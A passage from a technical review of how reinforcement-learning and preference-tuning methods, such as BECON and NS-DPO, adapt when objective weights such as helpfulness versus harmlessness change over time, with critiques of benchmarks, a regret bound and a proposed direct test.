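| One network, trained only for the current prices | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| A library of stored networks, as in the 2005 method | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.253 | **0.180** | 0.222 | **0.219** |
| Conditioned network without practice on earlier prices | 0.347 | 0.210 | **0.221** | 0.240 |

The library of networks nearly matched the conditioned network after sudden jumps but did worst by far when prices changed gradually. No network in the library had enough time to learn accurate predictions, so the agent kept discarding good new networks in favour of old ones whose predictions were too high. The single network settled on one policy, used it at all prices, and still beat the library. Practice on earlier prices helped a lot with sudden jumps but hardly at all with gradual changes, because gradual changes gave the network too little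 time to overfit to one set of prices. A benchmark with only one of these schedules would have ranked the methods misleadingly for the other.

### Reward just before and just after a change

Calculating regret requires the best possible score at every set of weights, which researchers often don't have. In *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) instead measure reward loss, which is the average reward over the last 50 episodes before a change in weights minus the average over the first 50 episodes after it.

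The test takes an agent through nine pairs of weights, with 800 episodes at each, and repeats this 30 times in each of three small grid worlds. In one world, the agent searches for trapped victims. It loses 5 points on the first objective each time it runs into a fire and 1 point on the second for every step.

The reward loss mixes several things together. Since each score is the best available score minus the agent's regret,

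$$\text{reward loss} = (S^{*}_{\text{old}} - S^{*}_{\text{new}}) + (\text{regret}_{\text{new}} - \text{regret}_{\text{old}})$$

The first part is the change in the best available score, which also distorts post-change utility. In the test, the weight on time rises from 0.34 in the first setting to 0.67 in the second. The score of an agent that rescues everyone in 20 steps without touching a fire then drops from −6.8 to −13.4, even if no better route exists.

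That part cancels out when researchers compare agents on the same task, but the old regret doesn't. An agent that learned the previous task badly has less performance to lose, so it can look more robust than one that learned it well. Abdelfattah and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting the average reward over the last 50 episodes at each setting. Neither measure covers the 700 episodes in between, so an agent that recovers by episode 60 could get the same results as one that recovers by episode 700.

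The researchers' algorithm keeps one policy for each region of the weights. When the weights move far enough, it stores the current policy if its rewards are steadier than those of the policy already stored for the region. It then continues from the stored policy whose weights are closest to the new ones. They compared it with two algorithms that prepare policies for the whole range of weights in advance, and with an agent that starts from a random policy after every change.

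When only the weights changed, the two prepared algorithms earned the most reward and the new algorithm came close. In a second experiment, a quarter of the objects also moved to random places every 100 episodes. The prepared policies became outdated, and in some cases they did worse than starting from a random policy. The new algorithm did significantly better than both. Preparing for every weight in advance therefore helps only while the rest of the problem stays the same. Models merged in advance for every balance of helpfulness and harmlessness could have the same problem when users start to send different requests.

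Abdelfattah and colleagues also tried continuing from the policy the agent had used last. They found no significant difference from starting at random, at least with weights drawn uniformly. The 2005 method started from the most suitable stored policy instead of the most recent one, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a developer planning to update a model by further training should consider which earlier version to start from.

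### What if the announced weights are wrong?

In Minecart, the agent always sees the correct prices. Bui and Huynh study a harder case, in which the announced weights can be noisy, late or incomplete. The agent also has a budget that limits the cost it may incur at each step, and this limit drifts too. The budget works much like a floor on harmlessness that a developer raises or lowers over time.

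Their method, BECON, combines the announced values with an estimate from recent history:

1. A small neural network reads the last few states, actions, rewards, costs and announced values. It summarizes them in a "belief", which includes a measure of its own uncertainty.
2. Another part of the system converts the belief into inferred weights and an inferred budget.
3. A gate decides how much to trust the inferred values. For objective $i$, with uncertainty $u_i$, the gate and the resulting weight are

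$$\alpha_i = \alpha_{\max}\, e^{-u_i}, \qquad \tilde w_i = (1-\alpha_i)\, w_i^{\text{announced}} + \alpha_i\, w_i^{\text{inferred}}$$

4. If necessary, BECON adjusts the results so that the weights sum to one. It combines the two budgets in the same way, using the average gate.
5. The agent chooses its actions using the combined weights and budget. During training, it pays a penalty for exceeding the budget, and the size of the penalty depends on both the belief and the budget.

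Suppose the announced weight on one of two objectives is 0.8, the inferred weight is 0.4 and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.5. If the uncertainty is 0.2 for both objectives, the gate is 0.41 and the agent uses a weight of 0.64. If the uncertainty is 2 for both, the gate is 0.07 and the agent uses 0.77, close to the announced weight.

Bui and Huynh tested BECON on simulated walking robots and on the heating and cooling of a large office building. Every 50 steps, the true weights moved 25 percent of the way toward a new random set, and the true budget moved 30 percent of the way toward a new value. For example, a weight of 0.8 would become 0.65 if the new draw was 0.2. Bui and Huynh also added noise to the announced weights and delayed the announced budget by 20 steps.

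The table shows the average weighted reward in the period after each change, for BECON and three earlier methods.

| Task | BECON | COLA | Q-Pensieve | GPI-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant-2d | **4.76** | 4.38 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| MO-Ant-3d | **3.71** | 3.25 | 1.59 | 2.98 |
| MO-Ant-4d | **9.44** | 6.86 | 7.51 | 8.76 |
| MO-Ant-5d | **3.73** | 2.75 | 3.16 | 2.41 |
| MO-Humanoid | **4.49** | 2.19 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
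| MO-HalfCheetah-2d | **4.58** | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| MO-HalfCheetah-5d | **5.81** | 3.51 | 1.38 | 4.11 |
| Building-9d | **7.09** | 7.05 | 6.86 | 6.21 |

The number in each name is the number of objectives. In MO-HalfCheetah-5d, a running robot balances speed, height and the effort of three groups of motors. BECON came first on every task, although its lead on the building task was tiny. The 0.00 for GPI-LS on MO-Humanoid probably means the robot fell over before the first change, since the measure is zero when an episode has no steps after a change.

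### How much of BECON's lead comes from tracking?

BECON was also the best method when nothing drifted. On MO-HalfCheetah-5d, its weighted score was 13 percent higher than COLA's with fixed weights and budgets, and its average over the whole run was 12 percent higher under drift. The gap widened to 66 percent only in the period after each change. Much of BECON's overall lead on that task could come from better control of the robot, so the post-change figures are the main evidence that it adapts faster.

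Those figures have no error bars, and the same measure ranged from 1.68 to 11.48 on MO-HalfCheetah-5d when Bui and Huynh changed BECON's settings. Setting $\alpha_{\max}$ to zero, so that the agent used only the announced weights and budget, gave 6.07, which is higher than BECON's 5.81 in the main comparison. Setting it to 0.25 gave 11.46, and trusting the inferred values as much as possible gave 1.68. Results were steadier on the other two tasks with these tests, where the best gate setting improved on an $\alpha_{\max}$ of zero by about 3 percent.

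It is also unclear how much the agent could learn from its history. In Bui and Huynh's formal model, each objective's reward depends only on the robot's state and action. The hidden weights affect how the experimenter scores those rewards, but the agent never receives that score. Apart from the robot's own behaviour, only the announced weights give the agent evidence about the hidden ones. Averaging recent announcements can reduce noise that varies from step to step, but the agent cannot tell from its history whether the announcements are consistently wrong.

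An assistant that had to discover a user's real priorities would need evidence that depends on them, such as a choice between two answers. The length of an answer doesn't provide such evidence. BECON's belief network is trained to predict rewards, costs and the announced values, without any evidence that depends on the user's real priorities.

The drift may have been fairly mild, too. If the weights move once every 50 steps and the random draws are uniform, the weight on one of two objectives will eventually vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. It would seldom go below 0.3 or above 0.7, so a fixed compromise could often do well. Faster drift spreads the weights more widely. On MO-HalfCheetah-2d, raising the drift rate from 5 to 40 percent increased the post-change score from 4.15 to 4.46, possibly because higher scores are available when one objective dominates, as with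 policies A and C.

The test provides even less evidence about the drifting budget. The cost at each step is 0.01 times the average squared action, so it can't exceed 0.01 if actions stay between −1 and 1. The budget ranged from 0.005 to 0.020, so much of the time no such action could have exceeded it. BECON never exceeded the budget, but the highest violation rate for any method on any task was only 0.24 percent. A test can only show whether an agent follows a safety limit if the limit rules out some attractive behaviour.

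Bui and Huynh acknowledge that they kept the environment fixed and did not test real deployment.

### How optimization suites move the front

Dynamic multi-objective optimization deals with a related problem, in which an algorithm searches for good values of some variables, such as the settings of a machine, while the objectives change. The algorithm usually maintains a population of candidate solutions and improves them over many rounds, called generations. The goal is to cover the whole Pareto front as it moves, so the algorithm doesn't need a weight until someone picks a solution.

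Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Continuous Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the standard way to build such a test. Each objective is a product of two functions, and a clock controls how they change:

$$f_i(x,t) = g(x,t)\,\mu_i(x,t), \qquad t = \frac{1}{n_t}\left\lfloor \frac{\tau}{\tau_t} \right\rfloor$$

The function $g$ determines which solutions are best, and the functions $\mu_i$ determine the shape of the front. $\tau$ is the generation number, and the brackets round down. If $\tau_t = 25$ and $n_t = 10$, the clock $t$ advances by 0.1 every 25 generations. A smaller $\tau_t$ makes changes more frequent, and a smaller $n_t$ makes each change larger.

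A simple case has two objectives, both of which the algorithm tries to minimize:

$$f_1 = g\,x_1, \qquad f_2 = g\,(1 - x_1^{\,p}), \qquad g = 1 + (x_2 - t)^2$$

The variable $x_1$ sets the trade-off, and the best value of $x_2$ is always $t$. An algorithm that found $x_2 = 0$ at the start and kept it would have $g = 1.25$ when $t$ reached 0.5, so its results would be 25 percent worse on both objectives. If the designer also varies $p$ over time, the front changes shape. At $p = 0.5$, a weighted sum can select compromises in the middle of the front, but at $p = 2$ it can select only the two ends. A method that uses weighted sums could therefore fail after a change in shape even if it reacted immediately.

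Other suites change different parts of the problem. An early design by Jin and Sendhoff kept the objectives fixed and changed only the weights used to combine them, which is the closest match to a shifting balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Shao and colleagues criticise the popular suites because changes come at even intervals and the best solutions move across a flat surface, and this regularity may favour some algorithms. They propose a replacement that uses the digits of $\pi$ to make the changes irregular but repeatable.

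It also includes "time-linkage", where the quality of earlier solutions affects later problems. Similarly, if an assistant refuses too often, people with borderline but legitimate requests may stop using it, which would change the mix of prompts the next version has to handle well. A test with a schedule fixed in advance would miss that effect.

Computing time can matter as much as accuracy. Shao and colleagues cite a forecasting method that took 100 minutes per run, compared with less than two minutes for the algorithm it was supposed to help. The objective could change again before such a method finished. A benchmark that counts only generations would miss this problem because it doesn't limit computing time.

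### When a benchmark changes more than it should

Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization*, found a more serious flaw in tests where the number of objectives changes. These suites are supposed to add or remove objectives and leave the others alone. But many take their formulas from older static problems, in which every objective depends on how many there are. In one common test, the first objective is

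$$f_1 = \sqrt{1+g}\;x_1 \;\text{ with two objectives}, \qquad f_1 = \sqrt{1+g}\;x_1 x_2 \;\text{ with three}$$

At the solution (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), $g$ is zero in both cases, but the first objective is 0.5 before the change and 0.25 after it. An algorithm that performs poorly after the change might be bad at handling an extra objective, or it might do worse because the problem itself is different. The flaw also undermines an earlier theorem that the old front remains part of the new one when an objective is added, because the proof assumes that the existing objectives stay the same.

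The same mistake is possible in a language-model test. Suppose a developer adds honesty as a third objective and also tells raters to stop counting false statements as harmful. The harmlessness scores before and after the change would then measure different things, so a jump in them would be weak evidence that the model had changed.

Shang and colleagues fix this by defining all the objectives, up to ten, at the start and then switching some of them on or off. They also reverse the sign of every objective, because leaving out one objective in the original problems removes the conflict among the rest, so a single solution is best for all of them.

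They then compared four algorithms on the corrected suite, with changes every 25, 50 or 100 generations. An algorithm that transfers knowledge from earlier problems did best overall. An algorithm with two simpler archives of solutions did best on several tests when only one objective changed at a time and changes came every 25 generations. Transferred solutions need some refinement before they are useful. As in Minecart, the best method depended on how much time it had between changes.

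### What carries over to language models?

The rewards in these benchmarks are the hardest part to carry over to language models. In Minecart, the agent receives an exact count of the ore it collects, and a change in price doesn't change what counts as a unit of ore. A language model usually learns from reward models, which can be wrong, and the standard of harm they encode may itself have changed. Tests with exact rewards and changing weights therefore can't show how a model would respond to a new definition of harm.

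Training also takes far less computing time in a simulator. The nine settings used by Abdelfattah and colleagues add up to 7,200 episodes per run, and they ran each algorithm 30 times in each world. At the nine hours per weight that Lee and colleagues needed for a language model, 30 runs through nine settings would take about 100 days on a single graphics processor, even if the labels were free. Researchers working with language models will probably use fewer runs and fewer changes, so error bars matter more, since BECON's results varied so much even in a simulator.

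Experimenters in these benchmarks also know the true weights at every moment. A language-model test can reproduce this if a program labels each pair of answers by combining separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If people mark the answer they prefer instead, the weights behind their choices are unknown.

Keeping the two scores separate also makes it possible to reuse old data when the weights change. The conditioned network can train on old experience under new weights because its memory contains the reward for each objective. A developer with separate scores for each answer can likewise work out which answer should be preferred at any weight, and MO-ODPO already trains language models this way. If the dataset contains only one overall label per pair, the developer has to collect new labels after the weights change.

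Minecart's varied memory may also be useful for language models. A model trained for a long time with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness will seldom write cautious answers, so pairs made from its recent answers would contain few good examples for a weight of 0.2. Keeping a wide range of older answers would help if the developer rescores them whenever the standard of harm changes.

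## What happens when preference labels switch from helpfulness to safety?

Relabelling preference pairs can give a language model the equivalent of Minecart's sudden price changes. Pairs dated before a chosen step favour the more helpful answer, and later pairs favour the safer one. Son, Bankes and colleagues ran this test in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2025), using Anthropic's data and Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the time-discounted variant of DPO mentioned earlier. When the switch came late, NS-DPO's accuracy at ranking test pairs was up to 20 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's. This is good evidence that discounting old labels helps after a large reversal, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can follow a trade-off while it is still changing.

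### How NS-DPO discounts old labels

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one fixed score. Son and colleagues let the score depend on the time $t$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

If the lock instructions score 2 points higher than the locksmith answer in January, a rater chooses them 88 percent of the time. If they score 1 point lower by December, the rate falls to 27 percent.

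A developer who trains a model at the present step $T$ wants the current scores, but all the labels come from earlier steps. NS-DPO makes no attempt to work out how the scores moved. It keeps the DPO loss and multiplies each pair's share of it by a discount that depends on the pair's age:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

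The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and when it equals 1 the method is ordinary DPO. A pair from the latest step, $T-1$, has full weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a pair from 50 steps earlier has about 8 percent of that weight.

Suppose the lock comparison appears once in each of 100 steps, and raters prefer the instructions through step 80 and the locksmith answer from step 81. Ordinary DPO weights all 100 labels equally, so its loss is lowest when the model gives the locksmith answer a 20 percent chance of being preferred, and the model still ranks the instructions first. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the last 20 labels have 65 percent of the total weight, so the model ranks the locksmith answer first.

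If the change had come at step 90, the new labels would have had only 43 percent of the weight, and NS-DPO would also have ranked the instructions first. A smaller $\gamma$ would fix that, but the model would then depend on fewer labels, which is the trade-off between noise and staleness described earlier.

### A small test with known scores

Son and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem with 16 possible answers. Each answer has eight features, and its score is the sum of those features, each multiplied by its own parameter. The parameters are $(1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0)$ for the first 33 steps, change gradually to $(0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1)$ over the next 33, and stay there until step 100. Each step has 20 training pairs, and step 101 has 100 test pairs.

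The comparison included ordinary DPO and sliding-window DPO, which trains only on pairs from the latest steps. Over ten runs, both NS-DPO and the sliding window did much better than ordinary DPO. The sliding window ended up about as accurate as NS-DPO but took longer to train, even with a window of 33 steps, which covered only the period after the drift. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse.

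NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80 percent for any $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, which is encouraging because a developer would rarely know the ideal value. But the target had stopped changing more than 30 steps before the test, so a wide range of discounts would put most of the weight on labels that were still correct. The experiment doesn't show how accurate the method is while the target is changing.

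### What the regret bound covers

Son and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a simplified problem. As in the artificial test, every answer has a fixed list of features, now $d$ of them, and the policy's preferences depend on the same number of parameters. The best parameters, $\theta_t^{*}$, may move in any pattern as long as the total distance stays within a known "variation budget":

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta_{t+1}^{*} - \theta_t^{*}\| \le B_T$$

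The budget caps the path length. In the artificial test, the parameters travel a distance of about 3.14, while a single jump from start to end would cover 2.83.

The argument for the bound has four main steps:

1. The error in the estimated parameters splits into a learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy labels, and a tracking error, which comes from labels that reflect earlier parameters.
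2. With $n$ pairs, the learning error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The tracking error is proportional to $B_T$ and grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because old labels then keep more of their influence.
3. Turning an error in the parameters into lost reward multiplies it by a factor of about $\sqrt{T(1-\gamma)}$. This factor grows as $\gamma$ falls, because heavy discounting leaves fewer pairs with much influence.
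4. Son and colleagues balance the two effects by setting $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$.

For the artificial test, this rule gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94, which is inside the range that worked well. The resulting bound, without constants and logarithms, is

$$R_T \lesssim d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

Regret here means the reward lost at step $T$, not a running total. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, while standard methods need four times as much when preferences don't change. The proof assumes a roughly steady supply of labels, so more data also means more time. If preferences keep changing at the same rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound rises as $T^{1/4}$.

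The bound can't hold for every pattern of drift that fits the budget. Suppose preferences stay the same through step $T-1$ and reverse at step $T$. The training labels are the same as they would have been without the reversal, so no method could detect it, and the regret stays large however many labels there are. But $B_T$ is fixed here, so the formula implies that regret shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. The mistake seems to be in a step of the proof that averages over time as if the drift were spread evenly. The result is more believable for steady drift, or for a change that happened well before step $T$.

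For a language model, the bound is at best a rough guide, because a neural network's features change during training and nobody knows the variation budget. Son and colleagues didn't use their formula for $\gamma$ in the language-model experiments.

### Writing the switch into Anthropic's data

The main experiment for helpfulness and harmlessness uses what Son and colleagues call the Time Varying Helpful Harmless dataset. Its prompts and answers come from the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's data. Son and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' choices with new labels:

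1. They gave each pair a random time stamp between 1 and 100.
2. ArmoRM, a reward model with separate outputs for different qualities, scored both answers in each pair for helpfulness and for safety.
3. In pairs dated before the change point, the answer with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred one. In later pairs, it was the answer with the higher safety score.
4. They made versions of the dataset in which the two scores favoured different answers in 70, 80 or 90 percent of pairs.
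5. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, on 15,000 pairs. They then tested it on 2,000 pairs with safety labels, which stand for the present at step 101.

The weight on helpfulness therefore falls from 1 to 0 in a single step. Because the time stamps are random, the mix of prompts is about the same before and after the change, and only the labels differ. This separates a change in the target from a change in the prompts, which are hard to tell apart in real data. But a reward model produced all the labels, so the experiment doesn't include any real change in people's preferences.

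The baselines were ordinary DPO and IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting to the preference labels. NS-DPO's lead over both grew as the change point moved closer to the present. It reached up to 20 percentage points when most labels flipped and the change came late. With 2,000 test pairs, random sampling would typically shift accuracy by only about 1 point, so it can't explain a gap that large.

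The late changes were hard for ordinary DPO because it had few new labels to learn from. With about 150 pairs per step, a change at step 51 leaves about 7,500 pairs with safety labels, while a change at step 81 leaves about 3,000, so four in five labels reflect the old standard. If the old and new standards disagree on 90 percent of test pairs, a model that has learned the old standard perfectly gets only 10 percent of them right.

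In another version, the labels change gradually between steps 33 and 66, as the weighting of ArmoRM's two scores shifts from one to the other. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points here. The lead depended on $\gamma$, but NS-DPO did better than ordinary DPO with both values that Son and colleagues tried.

### Did the method need to know when the change happened?

For the sudden switches in Anthropic's data, Son and colleagues set the discount with a formula that includes the change point $t_{\mathrm{cp}}$:

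$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\log 100}{100 - t_{\mathrm{cp}}}$$

This gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. Choosing $\gamma$ this way removes nearly all of the old labels' influence, wherever the change falls. The developer of a real assistant usually wouldn't know when the labels changed. The formula also fails for a change in the last few steps, since $\gamma$ becomes negative from step 96.

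The method didn't have this advantage in the test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts and answers. There, the labels switch from PairRM, a general-purpose reward model, to ArmoRM at step 51, 66 or 81, with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.95. The table shows the share of total weight on old labels for each case, assuming the same number of pairs at every step.

| Change point | Ordinary DPO | NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 | NS-DPO with γ set from the change point |
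|---|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 50% | 7% | 0.7% (γ = 0.91) |
| Step 66 | 65% | 16% | 0.6% (γ = 0.86) |
| Step 81 | 80% | 35% | 0.4% (γ = 0.76) |

With the fixed discount, NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 50 percent even when every training label flipped, while ordinary DPO failed to learn the new preferences. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on knowing the exact change point. But the latest change tested was at step 81, where the new labels had most of the weight. By the same calculation, the old labels would have most of the weight after a change at step 90.

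A developer who knows the change point can use the simpler method of deleting the older pairs and running ordinary DPO on the rest. NS-DPO may do worse than this, because it also discounts correct labels. If the change comes at step 81, a pair labelled for safety at that step gets only about 0.5 percent of the newest pair's weight, even though both were labelled by the same standard. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the whole weighted dataset is about as informative as 1,100 equally weighted pairs, while the simpler method would use 3,000. Son and colleagues tested sliding windows only on the artificial problem, so their language-model results don't show whether NS-DPO would beat deleting the older pairs.

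They also tried putting the time step in the prompt and training with ordinary DPO. This barely helped, possibly because the model had to generalize to step 101, which never appeared in training. Preference-conditioned models have an easier task, since MO-ODPO, for example, is trained on the full range of weights it will later receive.

NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on a version of UltraFeedback in which preferences stayed the same, so discounting did not appear to hurt performance there. A $\gamma$ of 0.95 reduces the 10,000 training pairs to the equivalent of fewer than 4,000, so the result suggests the dataset was larger than the task required. A developer with only a few hundred labels might well lose accuracy from discounting.

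### How large was the simulated shift?

Son and colleagues constructed these datasets so that the two scores disagree on at least 70 percent of pairs. ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety labels are correlated on Anthropic's prompts, so switching from one to the other in an ordinary sample would presumably flip the preference in far fewer pairs. Liu and Yan also found few conflicting pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, although that dataset uses different labels.

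Much of NS-DPO's advantage depends on a large share of labels reversing. Son and colleagues write that it performs about the same as ordinary DPO when 70 percent of labels or fewer change. But in their results for Anthropic's data, NS-DPO leads at 70 percent when the change comes late, so the threshold isn't exact.

Rebalancing an assistant usually causes a smaller change than the experiment's full switch from helpfulness to safety. If the lock instructions score 2 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on safety, the weighted label flips only when the weight on helpfulness falls below one third. Other conflict pairs flip at other weights. If these weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.5 would flip 30 percent of the conflict pairs, while the experiment's move from 1 to 0 flips all of them. NS-DPO might therefore make little difference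 to overall accuracy after a moderate shift, even if the new labels matter a great deal for a few dangerous requests.

The test on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions about global issues, uses a more moderate change and labels based on people's answers. The preferences shift gradually from those of respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Son and colleagues kept pairs where the two countries' preferences differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. NS-DPO scored above 60 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the methods that ignore time, and the gap reached nearly 10 points.

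The labels were drawn at random from each country's preference probabilities, which limits how high those accuracies can be. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer, even a perfect model agrees with a randomly drawn label only 70 percent of the time. The survey answers are real, but the drift is simulated by treating a difference between two countries as a change over time within one.

### Does higher reward accuracy mean safer answers?

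Son and colleagues measured reward accuracy but didn't test the answers their language models write. For DPO, the reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which depends on how much the answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A model can therefore rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the rejected answer.

Suppose the reference model gives the lock instructions 90 percent of the time and the locksmith answer 10 percent, and training changes these to 80 and 20 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward is about 0.07 for the locksmith answer and −0.01 for the instructions. An evaluator using safety labels would mark the pair as correct, although the trained model still gives the instructions 80 percent of the time.

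The way Son and colleagues trained their reference model could cause this problem. Before DPO, they followed the standard procedure and trained the model to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, without giving older answers less weight. If the labels switch at step 81, about four fifths of those answers would have been chosen for helpfulness. NS-DPO then has to reverse a tendency that this earlier training may have strengthened, and reward accuracy doesn't show whether it succeeded.

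Reward accuracy could also overstate how much the methods' written answers differ. Llama-2-7b-chat had safety training before the experiment, so it may refuse many dangerous requests whatever the later labels are. Generating answers to the test prompts and scoring them for both helpfulness and harmlessness would show how much the answers differ. It would also show whether a model had learned to refuse everything.

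### A moving weight, tested only at its end

The gradual version of the Anthropic test approximates a shifting trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels depend on a weighted sum of the two scores, in which the intended weight on helpfulness, $w_t$, falls from 1 to 0 over 33 steps. Halfway through, the labels reflect equal weights.

The published formula runs in the wrong direction, however. For steps 33 to 65 it gives

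$$r(x,y,t) = \frac{t-33}{33}\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \left(1 - \frac{t-33}{33}\right) r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)$$

Under this formula, the weight on helpfulness drops from 1 to 0 at step 33, climbs back to 0.97 by step 65 and drops to 0 again at step 66. Son and colleagues describe a gradual change, so they probably swapped the two fractions by mistake when writing the formula.

If their code contains the same mistake, the main result probably still holds. Ordinary DPO ignores the order of the pairs, so it would receive almost the same mix of labels either way. NS-DPO would have a slightly harder task because the later pairs in this period would favour helpfulness, but with $\gamma = 0.95$ the period has only about 14 percent of the total weight. The larger problem would be that the experiment no longer tested gradual drift.

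Even with the correct schedule, the researchers test the model only at the end, when safety alone determines the labels. They don't check whether a model trained at the halfway point would have found a good compromise, or measure adaptation lag. Measuring lag would require training models at several steps after the change and comparing them.

The loss gives a rough idea of the lag. If the lock comparison comes up once per step and raters switch after 50 steps, ordinary DPO needs 51 new labels before it ranks the locksmith answer first, while NS-DPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ needs 13. Real training would match these counts less closely, because each pair has a different prompt and the model has to generalize between them.

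NS-DPO also learns only one target at a time. Its loss has no separate terms for helpfulness and safety, and the finished model has no setting for the balance between them. If the developer later wants a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, they must train the model again on new labels that reflect that weight. Like other methods that learn from fresh labels, NS-DPO can follow a change in the weight or the standard even if nobody has stated the change.

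### Training on both sides of a conflict

Another approach is to prepare the model for a change in preferences before new labels arrive. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT) for people whose preferences conflict and change. The paper uses four pairs of opposing values: taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical decisions. These pairs don't include helpfulness and harmlessness.

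Each training example describes a situation and gives one answer for each side of the conflict. A careful investor and a bold one, for instance, would get different advice about the same opportunity. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are descriptions of the two preferences and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the matching answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PFT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda_+ \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, p^+) - \lambda_- \log \pi(y^- \mid x, p^-)\big]$$

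The model learns to imitate both answers, each in response to the preference it matches. This makes it a kind of preference-conditioned model that takes a description of the preference instead of a numerical weight.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on a new set of value conflicts. Each question offers several choices, and the model must pick one that fits the stated preference. Supervised fine-tuning means ordinary training on example answers.

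| Training | Accuracy for $p^+$ | Accuracy for $p^-$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, preference described in the prompt | 48.3% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on $p^+$ only | **94.2%** | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on $p^-$ only | 66.6% | **88.3%** | 77.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both | 90.1% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| DPO on both | 88.5% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| Controllable Preference Optimization on both | 89.5% | 84.1% | 86.8% |
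| PFT | 91.7% | 86.0% | **88.9%** |

Most of the improvement over one-sided training comes from training on both sides. PFT's average is about 2 points higher than the next best. Its lead was larger with one smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B (85.1 percent compared with 79.8 percent). The danger of one-sided training is also clearest with this model, where supervised fine-tuning on $p^+$ alone reduced accuracy for $p^-$ from 63.5 to 35.3 percent.

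Some of the headline claims are weaker than they look. On a second dataset, PFT's best accuracy of 96.67 percent ties with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on both sides. Wang and colleagues call PFT's score of 8.69 for written answers the highest, but DPO on both sides scored 8.93. They also report a 44.76 percent improvement in alignment with individual users, but the same figure appears in their results as Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions with several correct choices, so it may not measure an improvement.

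The theoretical argument is that training on two opposite preferences also prepares the model for those in between, because any point on the line between them is at most half the line's length from the nearer end. The argument assumes that the loss changes smoothly as the preference changes. It also applies to the other methods trained on both sides, which fits the small differences in the table. The main experiments test only the two opposite preferences, not a balanced one (the equivalent of $w = 0.5$).

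A trained PFT model can also infer a user's side from three earlier choices in its prompt. If the system always kept the latest three choices, it could adapt quickly, because a user who switched from bold to cautious would replace the whole history after three decisions. But a single uncharacteristic choice would then make up a third of the evidence. Wang and colleagues don't test a user who switches, and they list long-term tracking and continuous adaptation as future work.

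### What a direct test would need

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that tests a multi-objective language-model method on weights that change over time. The closest studies either change the target over time without giving the model separate objectives, as in NS-DPO, or vary the weights, but not over time.

In the set-up used by Lee and colleagues, two consecutive requests can have very different weights, but the model always receives the current ones, so it doesn't need to detect a change. Chen and colleagues compare answers from two separately trained models. The model with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused outright when asked for sexually explicit material. The model with equal weights also declined to write explicit content but offered a romantic scene focused on the characters. These answers illustrate two possible policies but don't show how either model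 would change into the other.

The relabelled Anthropic data could support a direct test with modest changes. ArmoRM scores each answer separately for helpfulness and safety, so a program can compute the preferred answer at any weight. A researcher could hold the weight on helpfulness at 0.8 for a while, then at 0.5 and then at 0.2, and train each method only on pairs dated before the current step. At regular intervals, reward models not used for the labelling would score each model's answers to new prompts. Models trained from scratch at each weight would provide estimates of the best available score, which are needed to calculate dynamic regret.

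The test should compare NS-DPO, using one fixed $\gamma$, with a sliding window and a preference-conditioned model such as MO-ODPO. In one run, the preference-conditioned model would receive each new weight in its prompt. In a second, it would have to infer the weight from recent labels, as NS-DPO effectively does. A third run could keep the weight at 0.5 but replace the safety score with one that permits lock instructions but not other burglary advice, a change MO-ODPO can't adapt to without retraining.

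## Do human preferences over AI answers drift?

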